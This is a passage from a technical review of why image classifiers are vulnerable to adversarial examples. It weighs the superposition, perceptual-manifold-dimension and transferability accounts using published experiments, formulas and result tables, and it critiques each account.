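where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Without superposition, the first row of $W^\top W$ is $(1,0,0,\dots)$, so only the first feature affects the first output. With superposition, the row is more like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, which gives an attacker many other inputs to use. Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks of up to 10% of the average input length. Gradient attacks had trouble because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, so they calculated the attacks from the weights. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable. More data would not help here, because superposition is the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. They were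 hesitant to say how much of this carries over to real networks.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. The rarer the features were, the more of them the model stored per dimension, and the more vulnerable it became. With attacks calculated as before, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. This high correlation is less surprising because the number of features per dimension and the strength of the attack both come from the same matrix $W$. The one exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored features as opposite pairs, where each feature overlaps with only one other.

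Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined most closely, mean interference was about twice as high in the non-robust one. Without superposition, 20 units can keep at most 20 of the 100 features apart, so the drop in superposition would explain why robustness reduces accuracy. The robust models also resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

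These experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but they let the attacker set every feature at will. An attacker of an image classifier controls only the pixels, so applying the result there requires assuming that tiny changes to pixels can raise thousands of features in the right combination.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet18 convolutional networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with increasing $L_2$ budgets. The list was eight times as long as the layer's output, and the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. The autoencoders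 rebuilt layer outputs more accurately for more robust networks.

Gorton and Lewis take a low reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. If a layer stores more features, more of them are probably active in any one image, so a reconstruction from a fixed number of directions leaves more unexplained. However, anything else that simplifies a layer's output will also lower the error. Gorton and Lewis could think of no such alternative, but there is at least one plausible candidate. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary networks spread more of their hidden activity over many minor directions. Activity that stays within a few main directions is easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also object, in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that reconstruction error is a proxy with untested confounds.

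Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features slightly. However, the average was only 128 for images attacked with FGSM, and an autoencoder may need more directions for any input unlike its training images.

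A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each direction's share $p_i$ of the autoencoder's total activity and defined the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}.$$

$F$ is 100 if 100 directions are equally active, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. If superposition were the cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should lower $F$. Adversarial training did lower $F$ in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. But with two classes, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when the network was made a quarter as wide.

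Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, and by dropping some if it doesn't. Their feature count depends on how well the autoencoder works, and they recommend using the count only for comparisons. The two studies used different datasets and measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, it is doubtful that adversarial training generally reduces superposition in real networks.

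### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by studying the final step of a classifier, where the feature directions are the weights for each class. Its toy task has $k$ classes. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for particular classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input $x$ into $m<k$ units, $h=W_ex$, and computes a score $z_c=w_c\cdot h$ for each class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer.

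If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the lead of a wrong class $t$ over the original class $s$ changes by

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta=\delta\cdot W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies. The best attack with an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)}{\|W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)\|_2}.$$

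In the trained networks, the layer stored the evidence for each class $c$ in nearly the same direction as $w_c$. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, even if $c$ is neither $s$ nor $t$. Take three classes in a plane with $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, and an attack from class 1 to class 2. If $w_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the product for class 3 is zero and the attack does not change its evidence. If $w_3=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the product is $-\sqrt2$, and the attack changes the evidence for class 3 about 1.4 times as much as the evidence for either of the other two.

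The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula closely. Their cosine similarity with $\delta^*$, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions it was zero.

This agreement is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, though. The network is linear, so the gradient of the lead is $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$ everywhere, and PGD follows gradients. The formula would hold even if the class directions were at right angles, in which case the attack would raise the evidence for $t$, lower the evidence for $s$ and ignore the other classes. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause. The best attack on any linear model follows the model's weights, and superposition only helps explain why those weights respond to irrelevant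 evidence.

In a control experiment with as many dimensions as classes, the network learned class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. But in this task the correct totals are linear functions of the input, so a wide enough linear network can compute them exactly. A network that does so for every input has no adversarial examples by definition. Classifying photographs has no such simple solution.

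Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension. In two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. More classes also give an attacker more wrong classes to target, which could make attacks easier without any superposition. But in a wider network, with ten classes in five dimensions, accuracy under attack was still 87.2%, which helps to rule out that explanation. In this task, then, having more classes per dimension makes a network more vulnerable.

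### Transfer and the arrangement of features

The same toy task offers an explanation of why attacks transfer, one of several that researchers have proposed. Rotating all the directions in the hidden layer by a matrix $Q$ doesn't change the best attack, since

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_t-Qw_s)=W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

On this view, the same attacks work best on two networks if their features are arranged the same way, even if the individual units look completely different. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that the training data determine the arrangement, because a network does best when features that often occur together interfere as little as possible.

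They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and compared the angles between class directions. The table gives the correlation of these angles between networks, for six classes in two dimensions, and the share of attacks that transferred.

| Training data | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
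| Inputs that occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Inputs linked in a ring, so that neighbouring classes occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

The networks in the first row all classify more than 95% of clean inputs correctly, yet they share almost no adversarial examples. The last row is less surprising, because two linear networks with the same arrangement compute the same function and so must have the same adversarial examples.

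When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was close to 100% and the classes ended up in a different order each time. If attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement, they should transfer poorly between networks fine-tuned this way. This prediction could be tested on real images.

Gorton and Lewis use a similar idea to explain why a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This explanation seems incomplete. If a perturbation towards "ship" consists of features that are unrelated to ships and merely overlap with the ship direction, a new network would learn to associate those features with ships and should do worse on clean photographs. The explanation works only if the overlapping features also tend to occur with ships, in which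 case the perturbation contains a predictive pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues said.

### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on each class score, computed from the gradients, with $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, which depends only on the final weights. They left out the original class and the target, which would match automatically.

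On CIFAR-10, the two lists had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. In one example with a narrow layer, an attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the weights.

Much of this correlation follows from the network's design. Every class score is a projection of the same two numbers, so anything that moves those numbers from "truck" towards "car" has to change the other scores in a fixed pattern. Actually changing the object in the picture would do the same. The correlation therefore describes the side effects of an attack and doesn't measure how easy the attack is.

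Their accuracy measurements are more directly relevant to that question. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Units in the narrow layer | Mean overlap of class directions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correctly classified images that the attack fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
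| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

The overlap between classes fell by four fifths, but the attack remained about as successful. The layer has ten units, enough for all ten classes. An overlap of 0.12 is also about what results from spreading ten directions as far apart as possible, since each pair then has a cosine of $-1/9$. So the final layer had practically no avoidable interference, and the attack still fooled the network on 85% of the images it had classified correctly.

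Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. The argument is fair, but the same figures are at least as strong evidence that interference between classes isn't the main cause. The view can still hold for earlier layers, which probably store many more features than the ten classes, but researchers can't identify those features from the weights.

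The correlation between the two lists also appeared without an added bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in transformers whose final layer has 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities. But the correlation measures the pattern of the attack rather than how easily it succeeds, and the network in the previous experiment was just as easy to fool when its final layer had enough dimensions.

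### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Some simple models are vulnerable without it. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to fool a logistic regression that used a single direction in a 784-dimensional space.

A network can also be vulnerable when it has room for every feature. In Li and colleagues' analysis of feature averaging, the network had about as many hidden units as there were clusters, yet gradient descent still merged the clusters of each class. This differs from superposition in the usual sense, where a network packs in extra features that a later layer can still tell apart.

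An older theory also involves interference between features, but attributes it to training rather than to a shortage of dimensions. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied inputs that each combine a few features from a basis, so there are no more features than input dimensions. They proved that during ordinary training, each hidden unit learns mainly one feature but also picks up a little of many others. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes the resulting weights as a large multiple of one feature plus a "dense mixture" of small multiples of the rest. These mixtures hardly matter on sparse natural inputs, but an attacker can add up their effects, as in the example with 10,000 features.

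According to this theory, adversarial training makes only small, local changes that remove the mixtures and leave the main features in place. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the perturbations looked like dense noise before adversarial training and more like parts of real images afterwards. If this is right, a network could lose most of its interference without losing any features, and robustness would require less capacity than Gorton and Lewis expect.

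## The view that each class fills most of the input space

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed an explanation for adversarial examples based on all the possible images, not just photographs, that a network would confidently call a cat. They concluded that these images spread out in almost every direction of input space, so some of them lie very close to any picture, including any picture of a dog.

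### The set of everything a network calls a cat

A perceptual manifold is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For a class $c$ and a confidence threshold $\tau$, it is

$$M_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D:\ p_c(x)\ge\tau\},$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values and $p_c$ is the network's probability for the class. Salvatore and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet.

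"Manifold" is a loose term here. A network's output changes continuously, so if its confidence is above the threshold at one image, it is also above the threshold at every image close enough to that one. The set of images above the threshold therefore has all $D$ dimensions in the strict sense, whether or not the network is robust. The classes also can't each fill most of the space by volume, because two classes can't both have a probability of 0.9 for the same image. With ten classes, the average class gets at most a tenth of the volume. Salvatore and colleagues measured dimension more loosely, by how many directions the images in the set spread out in.

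### Measuring the dimension

They drew samples from the set by gradient ascent. Each sample starts as static, with every colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The procedure then repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\big(x+\alpha\,\nabla_x\log p_c(x)\big)$$

until the network's confidence in class $c$ passes the threshold. This is a targeted attack on static, with no limit on the size of the change. For CIFAR-10 they used up to a million samples per class.

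They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along their main directions of variation (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix):

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is exactly $k$. If one direction has a variance of 9 and nine others have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is only 3.6, because the first direction has half of the total variance.

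The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension locally, by comparing each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the share of samples for which $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $t$ is $t^{-d}$. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.02% farther in 3,000. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with $d$, so for networks this method gives only lower bounds. Its estimates were still rising at a million samples.

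For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10, and the two-nearest-neighbours estimate was about 24. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. The samples look like static.

CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description, gave similarly high values for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and even for a string of random letters.

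Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If they are right, a network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would.

### A toy model of the distance

To connect dimension with adversarial examples, they modelled a class as a filled $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space, and calculated how far a random image is from it. The image $x_0$ and the ellipsoid's centre $c$ are uniformly random points in the cube. Each coordinate of either point has variance $1/12$, so each coordinate of the difference $x_0-c$ has variance $1/6$.

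The ellipsoid has no extent in the other $D-d$ directions, so nothing can shorten the difference there. These directions contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance. In the ellipsoid's own $d$ directions, the difference has a typical length of $\sqrt{d/6}$, and only the part that sticks out beyond the ellipsoid counts. If $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the total is approximately

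$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}\right)^2 .$$

For $D=3{,}072$ and $d=20$, the first term is 509 and the second is at most 3, so a random image is about 22.6 away from the class. When $d=D$, the first term vanishes and the result depends only on the axis lengths. A ball whose points are as spread out as static has $R=16$, which gives a squared distance of 44. If $R$ is above 22.6, a typical random image is inside the ball.

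The measurements follow the same trend. When gradient ascent started from static, the squared distance it covered was close to zero for the highest-dimensional classes and about 600 for the lowest. The second figure exceeds the model's maximum squared distance of $D/6=512$, perhaps because gradient ascent does not necessarily find the shortest path into a class. Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distances from photographs to the "truck" class, which were only slightly shorter than those from static.

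The inevitability theorems attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the input space or of the data, which training can't change. This view attributes them to the dimension of a perceptual manifold, a property of the network that a better training method might lower. It also doesn't depend on the assumption that photographs are spread through the cube, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found to be false for real image classes.

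### What the estimate owes to static

The main difficulty is that the samples start with nearly full dimension. Uniform static has the same variance, $1/12$, in every direction, so its participation ratio is $D$ before gradient ascent begins. If gradient ascent moves each sample only a short way, the ratio stays close to $D$. Even if it spread the CIFAR-10 samples along a single direction by a typical distance of 1, twice the usual $L_2$ budget, the participation ratio would still be about 2,935.

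The published values for ordinary networks are in fact almost exactly what static alone would give. A finite sample makes the participation ratio look too small, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out by how much. When every colour value is observed, their approximation for $N$ samples reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{estimated}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1N .$$

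A million samples of pure static therefore give an estimated dimension of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. Salvatore and colleagues reported about 3,060 and over 130,000 for their samples. They also found that the variances for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of static, and that their samples contain fine and coarse detail in the same proportions as white noise.

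So for an ordinary network, the estimate mostly shows that the class region is close to random images. This closeness is a real finding, but it is also what the dimension is supposed to explain. The second prediction, that higher-dimensional classes are closer to a random image, is therefore partly built into the method.

The estimated dimension depends on the images from which sampling starts. One critic repeated the sampling informally from images of a single flat colour, which vary in only three ways, and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbours estimate of about 13. By the same reasoning, sampling from photographs should give a participation ratio near 10 for an ordinary network, because a photograph needs only a slight change to enter another class.

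An earlier method starts from a training image instead of static. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a random flat slice of input space through the training image and searched the slice for an image that the network would assign to a different, chosen class. The fewer dimensions the slice needs for the search to succeed, the higher the dimension of the class. For a CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so each class had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure.

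This shows that the high values don't depend on noisy starting points, but it doesn't show that the classes are close, because the search can move any distance within the slice. If a flat boundary divides the space in two, almost any straight line through an image eventually reaches the other side. The method would then give a dimension of 3,071 however far away the boundary is.

### Dimension without fragility

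A robust classifier can also have class regions of nearly full dimension. In Tanay and Griffin's artificial images, the left half is noise and the right half is either black or white. A classifier that averages the 5,000 pixels on the right has no adversarial examples. If it assigns high confidence to "white" once this average passes 0.6, gradient ascent starting from static, which averages about 0.5, brightens each of those pixels by about 0.1 and stops. This shifts all the samples together, so they stay about as spread out as before, and with enough samples the participation ratio is close to the maximum of 10,000. Yet a clean white image is still at a distance of about 35 from the decision boundary.

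A person might well sort the same static in the same way. A network's class region should be compared with everything a person would put in that class, and natural photographs are only a small part of that. For example, people would still recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs if each photograph were shrunk to a quarter of the picture's area and the rest were filled with static. But if the colour values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, this change raises the participation ratio from about 20 to about 500. The same critic surrounded recognisable objects with strong noise and got about 250 from both estimates. There is still a gap with ordinary networks, since people don't see cats in pure static, but these results make its size very uncertain.

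A region's dimension is also a poor indicator of its volume. The space beyond a flat boundary has full dimension, but small random noise almost never moves a photograph across the boundary, even when the photograph is close to it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the region of adversarial examples around an image must have a very small volume, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would find an adversarial example.

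We may learn more about volume from the distances than from the dimensions. By the concentration bound for the cube, if more than half of all static is farther than $r$ from a region, the region fills at most $e^{-\pi r^2}$ of the cube. If the squared distance is 600, a class region of a robust network fills less than $10^{-800}$ of the cube. That would be exponentially smaller than a class region of an ordinary network whose classes divide up the static between them. This estimate holds only if the distances found by gradient ascent are close to the shortest ones, which nobody has shown.

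There is better evidence that decision boundaries are close to photographs in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and was usually not much greater in the directions between them. For the ordinary network, even the fiftieth change was too small to notice, while for the adversarially trained network the changes became visible at around the twentieth. This evidence doesn't rely on static, but it covers only 50 of 3,072 directions, and the search accepted any wrong class, so it doesn't show that every class is close to every image.

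### The comparison of 18 networks

If excess dimension causes adversarial examples, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. Both estimates of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, still about 25 times that of natural images. Among ImageNet networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, the participation ratio also fell as robust accuracy rose.

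The trend has large exceptions. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% had a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, which is nearly the value for static. By this measure, its "frog" region hardly differed from an ordinary network's, although the network was much more robust. A network with a robust accuracy of 71.1% had values of 140 for horses and 80 for deer. A few samples from such low-dimensional classes look like the right animal, although *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) finds that robust classifiers still sort images differently from people. Even for the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples vary match those of natural images little better than chance.

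None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have a low dimension, so the correlation doesn't come from training for it. But the robust ones were made robust by adversarial training or close variants of it, which moves decision boundaries away from images. If this training also moves the boundaries away from static, gradient ascent has to travel farther and replaces more of the original noise with patterns that the network responds to. The lower participation ratio would then be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

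The 2022 study, which shares two researchers with the 2026 one, found the opposite correlation for other kinds of robustness. Networks whose classes had a higher dimension coped better with random noise and with 15 common kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets also raised the dimension. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, because it improved performance but lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under attack, and they defined dimension differently, so the two results can both be true. Together, they show that lower dimension doesn't make a network more robust in every sense.

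An adversarial example also doesn't have to lie in a perceptual manifold, because an attack succeeds whenever a wrong class has the highest score. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network was never confident about random noise, but FGSM still made it misclassify more than half of the digits, though with very low confidence. Removing the high-confidence regions near an image therefore may not remove its adversarial examples.

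To show that dimension is a cause, researchers would have to change it directly. They could train networks with a penalty on the spread of each class region, without using adversarial examples, and compare their robust accuracy under AutoAttack with that of ordinary networks of the same design and clean accuracy. They would also have to measure the dimension from several kinds of starting image, because a network could lower its measured dimension just by giving low-confidence predictions on static. If the dimension fell from every starting point and AutoAttack still fooled the network on every image, low dimension would be a by-product of adversarial training rather than the reason it works.

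## Why some attacks carry over to other networks and others do not

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, and there are competing explanations for why. Networks trained on the same data should share any weakness that comes from that data, so attacks that exploit it should transfer between them. An attack that exploits accidents in one network's weights should fail on any other network. Researchers have found attacks of both kinds.

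### How often attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained small fully connected networks on each. They searched for the smallest change to each test digit that fooled one network, then tested the altered digits on the others. Digits altered to fool a network trained on the first half also fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but an identically shaped network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, about the same as the networks' normal error rate.

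The smallest possible change is a strict test of transfer because it stops just past the first network's decision boundary and fools the second network only if that network's boundary is at least as close in the same direction. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel in the same direction, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. So the networks had boundaries in similar directions but at different distances, even when they shared no training images.

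On larger images, transfer depends heavily on the attack and on the second network's design. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks under the same conditions. The table shows the success rates of six of these attacks, built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network for ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional, while ViT is a vision transformer.

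| Attack | Aim | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | Any wrong class | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| The same with ten small steps | Any wrong class | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | Any wrong class | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, adjusted using gradients at nearby points | Any wrong class | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
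| SU, using the image and a random crop | One chosen class | 100.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| L2T, using transformed copies of the image | One chosen class | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% |

The ten-step attack is much stronger than FGSM on ResNet-50 but transfers less well. The extra steps apparently fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share. The success rates for untargeted attacks include images that the second network would have misclassified anyway, so the 7.5% rate for ViT may be little more than its normal error rate.

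Targeted attacks are usually harder to transfer than untargeted ones, because the second network has to make one particular mistake out of 999, while an untargeted attack only has to weaken the evidence for the correct class. But L2T's success shows that the gap is partly due to the methods people use. Targeted transfer is also better evidence of a shared pattern, since even a 6.2% success rate is far above the 0.1% or so expected if the second network's mistakes were unrelated to the target.

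Attacks also transfer better when they are built on several networks at once. The ordinary momentum attack fooled ViT on 14.5% of images when Wang and colleagues built it on ResNet-50 alone, and on 32.2% when they built it on four convolutional networks together. An attack that works on all four is less able to rely on the quirks of any one of them.

Attacks built on adversarially trained networks transfer especially well to other networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built attacks on four small ImageNet networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on eight larger networks. Ordinary target networks correctly classified 32.9% of the attacked images when the attacks were built on ordinary networks, and 26.6% when they were built on adversarially trained ones. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 48.1% and 13.2%.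 A likely reason is that an adversarially trained network ignores many fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to change patterns that other networks also use.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that attacks built on neural networks also fool classifiers that use hand-built features. These classifiers work very differently inside, so the shared weakness is unlikely to come from the weights alone. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had earlier attributed transfer to different models learning similar functions for the same task.

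### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to build attacks that don't transfer. He trained one ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and then trained ten more from different random starting weights. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class. His version instead lowers

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

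where $f$ is the attacked network, $t$ the target class, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ the other networks and $y$ the correct class. The first term is small when the attacked network chooses the target. The second is small when the other ten still choose the correct class.

He tested each result on a newly trained ResNet18 that the attack had not used, and counted a transfer only if this network also assigned it the target class.

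| Attack | Budget | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's version | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD | $L_2$, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's version | $L_2$, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Ten networks were enough to steer the attack away from nearly everything that an eleventh would respond to. Many other ways to fool the attacked network remained within the same perturbation budget. These are adversarial bugs, which rely on quirks of that one network.

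Nakkiran then used his attack to repeat the experiment in which a new network learns from adversarial images relabelled as the next class in the list. With the $L_\infty$ budget, the new network's accuracy on clean test images fell from 23.7% to 2.5%, and it classified 75.9% of them as the next class. It had learned to match the visible patterns to the shifted labels, and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

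The low score in that second experiment doesn't prove that the perturbations contain no predictive patterns. Nakkiran's loss rewards perturbations that strengthen the evidence for the original class, so a perturbed cat image may contain extra fragile cat patterns. A network that learns to link those patterns with the label "deer" would do even worse on clean cat images.

Random target labels largely avoid this problem, because extra cat patterns would then appear equally often under every wrong label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran this version in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026). A network trained on ordinary adversarial images with random targets classified 62.0% of clean test images correctly. When they used Nakkiran's attack instead, accuracy fell to 11.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations from his attack contained almost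 no usable pattern from the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results as consistent with their thesis that fixing the flaws in models won't be enough. They also pointed out that the perturbations from his attack neither fooled other networks nor taught a new network the true classes. This fit the trend in their own experiments, where the architectures that learned most from relabelled images were also the ones that transferred attacks fooled most often. This is a good reply, because a new network learning the true classes from perturbations that fooled no other network would have been evidence against their view.

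### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which he could find no fragile pattern in the data. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every value is −1) or all white (every value is +1). Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A classifier that averages the values would withstand any change of up to 0.9 per value.

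He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels later in training.

Both kinds of noise are essential. If no labels were wrong, the network could fit them all using only the overall colour. The pixel noise makes each square slightly different, which lets the network memorise the mislabelled ones. Without it, a mislabelled white square would be identical to a correctly labelled one, and no network could fit both labels.

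Memorising them doesn't require a network to be so fragile. Among 10,000 such images, any two of the same colour will almost certainly differ by more than 0.18 in at least one value, so a classifier could fit every wrong label and still withstand changes of 0.09 to its training images. That is nine times the change that fooled the ResNet18.

The squares prove that a network can be vulnerable without any fragile pattern in the data, but they don't show how often this happens with photographs. Far fewer than one in ten CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, and ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 networks mostly finds perturbations that carry information.

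### How many ordinary attacks are bugs

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can find bugs deliberately. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks find them by accident. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. They then compared this average for the original image, $p$, with the average for the attacked image, $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance

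$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

This is zero if the attack doesn't change the four networks' average. To get a score, Crawford and colleagues divided it by the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the class the attack produced. A score of 1 therefore means that the attack changed the four networks' average as much as replacing the image with a real picture of the other class typically would.

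Crawford and colleagues used several cut-offs for bugs, the highest of which was 0.1. With two classes and confident networks, a score of 0.1 corresponds roughly to a drop in confidence from 99% to 95%, so images that score below it hardly affect the other networks. The table gives the share of successful attacks below this cut-off on CIFAR-10, using targeted PGD with 100 steps, for four ways of training a ResNet-50. The next part explains two of these training methods.

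| $L_\infty$ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Ordinary training on a robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
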